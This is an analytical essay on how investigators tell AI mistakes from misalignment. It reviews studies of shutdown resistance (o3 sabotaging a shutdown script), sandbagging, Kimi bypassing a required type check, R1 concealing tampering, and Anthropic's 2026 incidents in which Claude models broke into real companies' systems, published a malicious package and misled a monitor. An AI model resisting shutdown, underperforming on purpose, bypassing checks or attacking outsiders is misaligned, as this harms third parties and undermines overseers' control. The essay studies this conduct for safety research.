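Smith and colleagues use the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it whines in exactly the same way when the owner is obviously sceptical, that is some evidence that it is repeating a habit and not thinking about what the owner believes. *Model Incrimination* likewise argues that one action can't settle the question for an AI model, because confusion can lead to the same action as bad intent. Investigators therefore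 have to change the circumstances and see what the model does.

This definition answers the strongest version of Dekker's argument, which is that there is no fact about what someone knew. If "the agent knew the records were live" is a prediction about what the agent would do in other situations, it can be wrong regardless of who makes it or how the incident ended. The definition also doesn't require the agent to be conscious.

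But the definition has limits. When two descriptions predict a model's behaviour equally well, Smith and colleagues accept that there may be no truth about which is correct. Somebody also has to choose which situations to test, much as a manager has to choose the colleagues for a substitution test. The blog post also suggests that one part of a model might drive an action while another represents it as bad. There may then be no yes-or-no answer to whether the model "knew" the action was bad, just as there may be none for a technician who could have recalled a rule but didn't think of it.

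### Systematic and incoherent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, avoid most of these problems by measuring how consistent a model's errors are. They run the model many times on the same task and compare the results with a target, such as the right answer:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the target. Variance measures how much the runs differ from that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's "error-incoherence":

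Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose that a programming task has two tests, and that a pass scores 1 and a fail 0. Agent A passes the first test on every run and fails the second on every run. Agent B passes each test on half of its runs, at random. Averaged over the two tests, the results are:

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
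| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Both agents fail half of their tests, but A always fails in the same way. In this example, error-incoherence is also the chance that a failure would disappear on another run. If we pick one of each agent's failures at random and rerun the test, B has a 50 per cent chance of passing and A has none.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Task difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because errors were also more incoherent in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, even though accuracy was about the same.

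Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models on easy questions but at least as incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent can't average several attempts at an irreversible action.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their summary gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They tested models from summer 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones. Their method also needs a well-defined target, so it is hard to use on the open-ended work where a hidden goal would matter most.

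The paper calls failures that come mainly from bias "systematic misalignment", but an error can be systematic without involving knowing misconduct. The B-17 pilots kept pulling up the wheels because two switches looked the same. An agent that always mistook live records for test data would also err consistently without knowingly doing anything wrong.

Bias can also come from training. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the model departs, on average, from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. A model with only the second kind does exactly what its training rewarded. The researchers believe the second kind was negligible in their tests but worry that it could dominate where developers specify the objective badly.

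Misconduct can also look incoherent when the model knows what it is doing. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that the model Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed a required check in 13 per cent of its attempts at a programming task. If we score each attempt as 1 for complying and 0 for bypassing the check, the error is 0.13, the squared bias is about 0.017 and the variance is about 0.113. The error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is therefore 0.87, yet the post concludes that Kimi bypassed the check on purpose.

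Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. They recommend checking whether the player does this repeatedly, which would suggest cheating, or only once, which would suggest a mistake. But a player with poor eyesight could make the same wrong call all afternoon, and a cheat might make it only once, on match point. Checking whether the wrong calls nearly always favoured the player who made them would reveal more.

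### Cases that fit neither definition

Kimi's behaviour is hard to classify. The check had found many existing errors in the code, and Kimi's reasoning often included complaints that fixing them would be a lot of work, and sometimes the claim that its own approach was more "proper" than the user's. The blog post calls this laziness and finds no substantial evidence that Kimi knew the developer would disapprove. Kimi meant to get round the check, so this was not an AI mistake in the ordinary sense, but the evidence doesn't establish misalignment either.

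The same model may have reasoned in a self-serving way in another experiment. According to a reader's comment on *Why did my model do that?*, Kimi read a file containing a secret number. It called this legitimate 80 per cent of the time when researchers asked about it as Kimi's own action, but never when they described it as someone else's. People also judge themselves more leniently than they judge others, and one interpretation is that Kimi could apply the rule but rationalised an exception for itself. However, the first-person question continued a conversation in which Kimi had already read the file, so it may only have been staying consistent with its earlier action.

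An agent can also be indifferent to a risk. Suppose an agent estimates in its reasoning that there is a 20 per cent chance the company would object to a deletion, and it deletes the records without asking. It didn't know it was acting against the company's wishes, but it realized it might be. In criminal law, a person who knowingly takes an unjustified risk is reckless. Anthropic found something similar when it investigated overly aggressive actions by its Claude Mythos Preview model. As *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarizes the finding, the model's drive to finish the user's task outweighed the riskiness of its actions.

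A developer could deal with such cases by deciding beforehand how much risk an agent may take without asking.

Bau Lab (2026) describes an agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret, and attributes this to "correct values with catastrophically poor judgment". The agent may have understood that it was destroying the server without realizing that its owner would object. If so, it made an AI mistake, but a clearer warning that the server would be lost would not have helped, because the agent needed to know how much its owner valued the server compared with the secret.

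Investigators can therefore learn more by asking separately whether an agent understood the effect of its action, whether it expected anyone to object, and how sure it was. They may be able to answer all three questions even when neither "AI mistake" nor "misalignment" fits.

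## Testing why a model acted

Investigators can rerun an agent in slightly different situations to find out what it understood and whether it expected anyone to object. This is the main technique of model forensics. *Model Incrimination* describes a protocol in which investigators read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then test them by changing the model's instructions or surroundings.

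Suppose the agent that deleted a company's customer records left a chain of thought that doesn't show whether it was confused or knowingly deleted them to finish its task. If it was confused, a label saying that the records are live should nearly stop the deletions. If it knew they were live, the label adds no new information, but an easier way to finish the task should reduce the deletions. The investigators restore the files, restart the agent from just before the deletion and run it 100 times under each condition. If it deletes the records in 40 runs with the original set-up, 3 with the label and 38 with the easier route, confusion is the better explanation, although the label could also have worked as a warning to an agent that already knew.

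Investigators can test the model's reasoning in a similar way. They resample the model many times from just before a sentence of it and from just after, and compare how often the bad action follows. A large difference means the sentence made the action more or less likely.

Garzón couldn't repeat his journey without remembering the crash, and the colleagues whom investigators might consult for a substitution test also know about it. Investigators can rerun a model with only the text it had before it acted, so hindsight can't affect what it does. They lose this advantage if they instead ask the model to explain its action afterwards, because the text it is given then includes that action.

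### The dispute over shutdown resistance

The best-known dispute of this kind is about models that avoid being switched off. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

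Critics pointed out that the models had conflicting instructions, since they could not both solve all the problems and let the computer shut down. Palisade tried clearer wording, which reduced the sabotage but did not end it. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47 per cent of runs when the prompt told it to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran its own version, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each condition:

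| Instructions to Gemini about shutdown | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| None before the warning | 7% |
| Comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown means being wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The team counted even trying to save answers first as a failure, which may be why Gemini did worse here than in Palisade's tests. Gemini's chain of thought also suggested confusion, because it often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. The team's clearest instructions ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini as well. The team concluded that the experiment was better evidence of accidents caused by ambiguous instructions than of models pursuing their own agenda.

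BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports a small replication with Palisade's code. The model o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instruction, and in none of 100 with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's. The second result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, and a rate that high would matter for an agent that thousands of people use.

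One of Palisade's researchers replied that telling models to prioritise shutdown had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) gives Palisade's fullest results, from more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. That figure is not typical, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

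The two groups disagree less than it seems. The Palisade researcher attributed much of the resistance to a drive to finish tasks, not to a wish to survive, and said that Palisade had never claimed otherwise. Palisade tested for a survival motive by warning models that they would "never run again" after the shutdown. Every model it tested resisted more, but Palisade thought the models had probably recognized the story as fiction.

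In telling AI mistakes from misalignment, whether a model knows it is disobeying matters more than whether it wants to survive. A model given two conflicting instructions may honestly choose the wrong one, but a model that has read that shutdown takes priority over everything else is much less likely to be confused. If it disables the shutdown script anyway to finish some sums, a drive to finish tasks explains its behaviour but doesn't make it a mistake, unless the model really believes it is solving a puzzle.

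Clearer instructions can also stop behaviour that confusion didn't cause. A driver who slows down at a speed sign may have already known the limit and needed only a reminder. The Palisade researcher argued that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour. Google DeepMind's last condition is more convincing because it removed the conflict without adding a stronger order. If the models had a survival drive, they would still have had a reason to resist after finishing the task, but none of the three did.

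### Kimi and the type errors

The investigators who studied Kimi K2 Thinking, the model that bypassed a required check in 13 per cent of its attempts, worked from predictions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes the task, in which Kimi had to add a type checker to a code library and then commit a small file. The type checker, which finds places where a program handles the wrong kind of data, blocked the commit until Kimi either fixed the library's existing errors or found a way round the check.

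Kimi bypassed the check less often as the investigators reduced the number of errors to fix, and the rate fell smoothly, as expected if Kimi was avoiding work. If Kimi had instead misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. The falling rate might also mean that Kimi doubted it could finish so many repairs, but its complaints about the amount of work make laziness more likely.

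The investigators then tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove. If it did, they expected it to hide what it had done, so they let it choose how much of its work to submit for review. Only a broad review would catch the workaround. Kimi was no more likely to choose a narrow review after bypassing the check than after fixing all the errors.

This is weak evidence that Kimi didn't know, as the post accepts. Kimi might have recognized the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to conceal it. People who knowingly break rules at work often do so openly, like the shunters who stood between the wagons in front of their colleagues. Suppose that we think it equally likely beforehand that Kimi knew and that it didn't, and that the test would expose a model that knew only 30 per cent of the time. Finding no cover-up then lowers the probability that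 Kimi knew from 50 to about 41 per cent:

P(knew | no cover-up) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.35 / 0.85 ≈ 0.41

### Whether confusion explains o3's low scores

Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues also studied sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. They gave models ten easy arithmetic questions and a document warning that any model scoring above 50 per cent would not be deployed and would lose its knowledge of arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 sandbagged in 60.5 per cent of runs and o3 in 31.6 per cent.

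Both models seemed to be protecting themselves, but R1's chain of thought suggested another explanation. The prompt said that the researchers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. R1 sometimes concluded that they wanted it to qualify, which required getting at least half the answers wrong.

The researchers tried to remove this confusion without telling the models to do their best. In one version, they deleted the sentence about deployment, marked the warning as a note for developers and made the document longer. In another, they moved the warning to a log of deleted text, with an explanation that the policy still applied but that models weren't supposed to see it. These changes reduced sandbagging to 4.2 per cent in R1 and zero in o3. The researchers concluded in the post that ambiguous instructions "fully explained" the behaviour of both models.

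Bronson, a researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 by Apollo Research and OpenAI, disputed this in the comments on *Why did my model do that?* In the earlier study, o3 had sandbagged when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when a high score had unrelated consequences. One of the post's authors replied that confusion could explain this pattern too, because only a threat to deployment conflicted with the sentence about deployment. Bronson then shared results from prompts without that sentence. With many of these prompts, o3 still sandbagged when the threat concerned deployment or unlearning, and it never sandbagged to a statistically significant degree when the consequences were unrelated. The author accepted that this answered the objection and regretted wording the conclusion so strongly.

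Bronson's comparison is better evidence than the disappearance of the behaviour, because a sentence can't confuse a model if it isn't in the prompt. The comparison supports Bronson's claim, which was only that avoiding the consequences explains some of o3's sandbagging. The author remained confident about R1, and pointed out that the team had designed its changes for R1 and applied them to o3 without adjustment, so it had not searched for a prompt that would make o3 look innocent.

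Bronson also worried that a model may talk itself into believing that the user wants whatever it is about to do. Its chain of thought would then look confused, and investigators who accept confusion too readily would clear the model. Reading more of the reasoning may not settle whether the model was really confused. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues did not have o3's full chain of thought, but Bronson reported that the full version usually gave conflicting reasons.

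### Stated reasons and hidden ones

A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that affect its behaviour. In Palisade's tests, some OpenAI models reported that they had ignored the shutdown instruction because it came from the user, whose instructions rank below the developer's. But when Palisade moved the shutdown instruction to the developer's instructions, the models resisted shutdown more often.

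Singh, Kroiz and colleagues compared the reasons a model gave for its actions with the effects of removing those reasons from the scenario. They asked another model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email seeking funding for a company whose files showed that its main client was using its product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi disclosed this to the investors in 65 per cent of runs. When it had to justify its edits in these runs, it mentioned protecting investors every time, the law 97 per cent of the time and ethics only 84 per cent. Yet removing the ethical problem cut disclosure to 35 per cent, about three times the effect of any other single change. Kimi did put human rights first when the researchers made it rank its motives, so the reasons it gave also depended on how they asked.

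Changing one thing at a time can also hide a cause. Moving the company's activities from Myanmar to Sweden barely affected disclosure at first (65 to 59 per cent), but reduced it from 19 to 3 per cent after the researchers had removed several other reasons to object. Kimi had several reasons that could each lead to disclosure, so removing one often changed little. Mahon, by contrast, thought that each of his ten circumstances was necessary for the Erebus crash, and that removing any one would have prevented it.

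Investigators would sometimes be unlikely to guess a model's motive. In another experiment, R1 found a note admitting that someone had made a test too easy, to keep AI models out of autonomous weapons. Researchers then asked R1 whether it had noticed anything suspicious. It concealed the tampering in 46.9 per cent of runs when an earlier instance of R1 had written the note, but in only 7.4 per cent when a whistleblowing employee had written it. R1 often reasoned that it was the same model and should act consistently. It doubted the note about equally often in both cases, so greater trust in its predecessor doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers kept resampling to exclude sentences about the earlier instance, concealment fell to 33 per cent, so those sentences contributed to the concealment but did not fully explain it.

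### Tests that models recognize

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from one that thinks its actions have real effects. Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* mentions research by Lindner and colleagues in which Gemini models realized which bad action a test was designed to detect and deliberately took it.

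Singh, Kroiz and colleagues checked for this in the funding experiment and found that Kimi K2.5 behaved almost the same whether or not it wrote that it might be in a test. But a reader pointed out that Kimi may have recognized the test every time and mentioned it only sometimes.

Researchers have used probes to try to avoid relying on what models write. Probes are small classifiers trained to detect something, such as deception, in a model's internal activity. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two existing deception probes on text with no deceptive intent, including sarcasm, wrong answers given as a game, and a deceptive line that the model recited like an actor in rehearsal. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive, so a flag from one of them can't show that an agent meant to deceive its user.

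### Incidents that outsiders can't rerun

Most incidents happen outside experiments. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched X for screenshots and shared conversations that seemed to show AI systems acting covertly or against their users' wishes. A language model scored the posts from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that scored at least 5. Nearly three-quarters scored exactly 5, the score for cases where an innocent explanation seemed less likely but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the report's credibility was in some doubt.

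The scoring was fairly consistent. On 52 test posts, agreement between two human experts was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and agreement between the language model and their joint verdict was 0.77. This shows that the raters interpreted the posts similarly, but they could all have mistaken a confused agent for a scheming one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing the language model to classify unclear cases as ordinary errors. They consider the data good enough to suggest hypotheses and reveal trends.

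According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, investigators testing those hypotheses need at least the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time, not just a screenshot. Even these may not be enough if the agent used live services that have since changed. Another language model could simulate the services' replies, though an unconvincing simulation might make the agent suspect it was being tested.

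The highest-scoring incident shows how much information outsiders usually lack. An agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post shaming him. Its owner later released the agent's standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour. Outsiders can run another agent with those instructions, but they would also need the original agent's full history to restart it from the moment of the rejection.

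Even a perfect copy wouldn't reproduce one particular run, because models choose their words partly at random. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites an analysis of an autonomous agent that calls this a fundamental limit on reconstruction. This matters less to a developer who wants to know how often a model will do something and under what conditions. But if reruns show an agent deleting live records out of confusion in nine cases out of ten and knowingly in the tenth, they can't show which happened in the incident. Investigators have to return to the original transcript to find that out.

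### Where judgment still enters

Investigators know the outcome when they decide which explanations to test, although the rerun model has no information about it. They also need a rule for when to stop. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues could have stopped investigating o3 when its sandbagging disappeared, and only Bronson's further comparisons showed that this would have been too early. An investigator who already suspects scheming might settle on that explanation too soon.

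Someone also has to decide what counts as bad behaviour. When Gupta and colleagues regraded the same model answers, the share classified as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on which language model did the grading and whether borderline scores counted. The maintenance sites similarly chose different punishments for the same conduct. The remedy is for researchers to choose the threshold before seeing the results and to publish it.

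Investigators must also decide how much evidence is enough. *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments, because nobody can observe a model's true motive directly. Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence: what a model does, what harm this causes, and why the model does it. They would accept claims about intent only when there is evidence of the third kind, which requires experiments that rule out other explanations. They cite Palisade's work as an example of missing controls, but they describe it as a study of self-preservation and overlook Palisade's own doubts about that explanation.

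One objection to this standard is that waiting for proof could be disastrous if a model is dangerous. Gupta and colleagues reply that weaker evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as nobody presents it as conclusive. A developer who can't tell whether an agent was confused or misaligned could also reasonably guard against both while still describing the cause as unknown.

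It is also unclear how often these methods would recognize a misaligned model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of worrying behaviour that turned out to have less sinister explanations. The models may have been mostly innocent, or the methods may be better for finding innocent explanations than for detecting intent. The post suggests checking this by giving investigators two agents that do the same harmful thing for different reasons. One agent has to repay a friend but also has secret instructions to send $500 to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. The other has no secret instructions, but the researchers edit its record so that the wrong address appears everywhere and the payment looks the same. The investigators have to work out which agent knew it was using the wrong address. They can then be told whether they were right, which isn't possible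 after a real accident.

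## Anthropic's 2026 security incidents: a revised label

Anthropic investigated the same break-ins twice in the summer of 2026 and reached different conclusions. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September, called the models' actions misaligned.

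The incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access but didn't say which systems they could attack. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the models could in fact reach the internet. Three models broke into real systems:

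- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the information on its assigned target. It then found a real company with nearly the same name, copied its users' data and deleted some records. Four separate runs attacked this company.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security firm's database.
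- An unreleased research model lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down after 24 hours. It searched nearby addresses and broke into another company's system, but stopped when it recognized the company as real.

### The July verdict

In July, Anthropic argued that whether an action is aligned depends on how the model understands its situation. The models were prompted to attack something and told they had no internet access, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. By that reasoning, the break-ins were AI mistakes.

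Most of the evidence for what the models believed came from their chains of thought. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

The July report reads much like new-view safety research. Anthropic cited a "blameless postmortem culture" and approached the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It acknowledged that nobody had properly checked the exercises for internet access or monitored them as they ran. But it did not completely excuse the models. It wrote that Mythos 5, whatever it believed, went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour.

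The label changed in two steps. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The September assessment renamed the alignment issues "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". By then Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

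### What Mythos 5 did when the evidence changed

The main evidence of bias comes from showing the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to be signs of real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had explicitly judged about 1 per cent of them that way, attributed 72 per cent to the simulation, and ignored the question for the other 27 per cent.

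This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The researchers asked the copies whether each output was real, but nobody had asked Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had also read a false prompt that it had some reason to trust, which the copies hadn't seen. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the copies would mistake simulated outputs for real ones, though it says in its July report that such exercises commonly include realistic details.

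Even so, Mythos 5 should have lost trust in the prompt as signs of a real system accumulated. Suppose the prompt made the model 99 per cent sure it was in a simulation, and each sign was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten independent signs, the odds would favour the real internet by about 10 to 1 (2¹⁰ = 1,024, against 99). The signs would not be independent if someone had built a replica of the internet good enough to produce all of them. But almost any evidence would fit that explanation, and such a replica is a strange thing to assume in a test exercise.

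The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it said they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. That figure fell to 15 per cent about 180 actions later and was near zero when the model published. When the researchers asked for a probability at one early point, Mythos 5 gave 5 per cent. When they asked why it was continuing anyway, it called that number "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2 per cent or less. Across all such exchanges, it withdrew its admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

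Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding clues that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs, the same as before.

When the researchers added a blunter line, stating that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. In 22 per cent of these runs, it instead looked for a simulated place to publish the package.

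If Mythos 5 had simply been confused, the strong clues should have reduced the attacks. If it had known all along that the target was real and not cared, the blunt statement should have changed little, unless the statement worked as a warning. The two results best fit a model that kept going as long as it could tell itself the target might be fake, like a person who suspects that a package contains drugs and avoids looking inside.

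In a third experiment, which had less to do with belief, the researchers inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three turns since. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The reminder gave it new information, because the original prompt had set no limits. But the model could still read the reminder three turns later, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the drop. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity gave it a kind of momentum.

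There were also hints that Mythos 5 was less sure it was in a simulation than its writing suggested. It was twice as likely to admit possible harm when told that its operators wouldn't read the answer (27 per cent against 13). A tool that translates a model's internal activity into text produced text suggesting "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation. The tool can produce false text, and Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

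### The other models

The research model did much more to find out where it was. It spent about 50,000 tokens, or fragments of text, testing and debating whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was a replica. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66 per cent of its evidence pointed to a real system, whereas its own reasoning at the time had put the figure at 31 per cent. The model reached the same conclusion in 75 per cent of replays, so the conclusion wasn't a fluke.

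The model's decision to stop was more of a fluke. When the researchers reran it from the point where it recognized the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, it would still have a 57 per cent chance of continuing after 100 actions (0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.57). In July, Anthropic had treated that decision as grounds for cautious optimism and a possible sign that more advanced models behave better, which looks like outcome bias in the model's favour.

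The research model also had no approved way to give up. When the researchers let it end the task if its environment had failed, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke its own target by accident, realized the task was impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped it. It tried seven more times, and during the same run it broke into a third party's system. Like the railway shunters with couplings that were too short, these models had a job they couldn't complete within the rules, though nothing forced them to attack a third party.

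Opus 4.7 had a different false belief, which was that it had permission. When the researchers asked whether its target was a real company, it said yes 89 per cent of the time. But it also said 75 per cent of the time that it was authorized to be there, usually because the company's name matched and the exercise network could reach it. Evidence that the company was real therefore made almost no difference. In reruns, the model acted against the company in 69 per cent of cases with the original record and 67 per cent with a registration record showing a business several years old. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

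Opus 4.7 seems to have been mistaken about permission and fairly easy to correct. In July it had looked the worst of the three models because only it had continued after recognizing a real system. By September Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5. The order changed because the researchers were now considering how each model had treated the evidence and what would have stopped it, as well as what it had said about its target.

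### What changed the verdict

Dekker's critique would lead us to suspect that Anthropic chose whichever label suited it. The July label helped distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI, whose models had broken out of a test environment on their own. The September label was more embarrassing and so is more credible, although a company can gain from presenting a failure as an unsolved scientific problem.

Outcome bias doesn't explain the change in label. Anthropic already knew in July that 15 systems had installed the package and that Opus 4.7 had reached a database of real data. The fourth incident was new, but Anthropic considered it less worrying than the others.

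Most of the change came from new experiments and a stricter view of what counts as evidence. Anthropic wrote in September that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". One of its automated monitors also relied too heavily on the model's own account. When the monitor could read the chain of thought, it flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify them as harmless. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50 per cent.

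But some of the change in label came from a change in the standard Anthropic applied. The transcript available in July already showed that Mythos 5 had briefly recognized that it was on the real internet and had never systematically tested whether it was right to dismiss the idea. Anthropic called beliefs like Mythos 5's arguably reasonable in July, but in September it called the model's assessment "negligent".

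In the September report, "misalignment" also covers more than knowingly acting against what users or developers want. Anthropic says Mythos 5's actions were "consistent with the model knowing" it was on the real internet, which is weaker than saying it knew. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some much milder cases, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. "Unintended model actions" is a safer label for a first report because it doesn't commit the company to a view about what the model knew.

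### Who had a duty to check

The experiments can't establish the September verdict by themselves, because its terms also depend on standards that somebody has to choose:

| What the researchers found | Anthropic's description | What the description also assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 rarely called the evidence real, though copies of it usually did | Biased reasoning | How far a model may trust its prompt |
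| Clues that the internet was real didn't reduce its attacks | Recklessness | How much risk to outsiders an exercise can justify |
| It never ran systematic tests of whether the internet was real | Negligence | A duty to run them |
| Opus 4.7 questioned its authorization in 1.5 per cent of reruns | Recklessness | A duty to ask |

"Recklessness" covers two different failings here. The legal sense, knowingly taking a risk, fits Mythos 5, which published the package after writing that doing so would be wrong on the real internet. Opus 4.7 hardly thought about permission, which is closer to negligence.

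The models in the exercise had no instructions to check whether their targets were real. In July, Anthropic applied something like Reason's substitution test when it suggested that a human participant would probably have realized that the exercise was no longer just an evaluation. This is plausible, because Mythos 5 had tried to find money to pay for a phone number so that it could open an email account. Anthropic could test the suggestion by giving security professionals the same misleading prompt and the same outputs, without telling them what happened.

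A duty to check would not have been enough. The research model checked at length, got the wrong answer and attacked a real company. A better rule would require a model to stop unless it has good evidence that nobody outside the exercise can be hurt. Mythos 5 had accepted part of this rule when it wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real.

If Mythos 5 was negligent for not testing whether the internet was real, then Anthropic and Irregular, who ran the exercises, were also negligent for not testing whether the models could reach it. btw.media similarly argues that the incident began when the two organizations assumed the exercise was sealed without proving it. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic discovered the break-ins only when it reviewed old transcripts. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre,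 said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this and other companies' incidents was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

Anthropic called the behaviour misalignment but still looked for earlier causes. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only the first was trained on impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic released the second because employees found it much more usable, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation. It now calls this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. In a later experiment, a copy of the model trained on more of these impossible tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic still hasn't identified a single root cause, but its choice between the two versions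 is the kind of trade-off Hollnagel describes, and a finding of "misaligned model" alone would have left it out.

### Whether another assessor would agree

Anthropic says that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about how to interpret the evidence and what it means for a model to hold a belief. It signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident period. The agreement ran for an initial eight weeks and could be extended. METR had not published any findings on the incidents by early December 2026.

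METR published two other reviews of Anthropic's work that autumn, and they show how much the terms of access matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but redacted nothing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If Anthropic did the same to a review of the incidents, readers would learn whether METR agreed with the label but might be unable to check METR's reasons.

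The closest thing to a second opinion is about another incident with the same model. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its security tests had acted against real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately given them internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5. AISI's researchers were more cautious about what the agents believed than Anthropic had been in July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes them as not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

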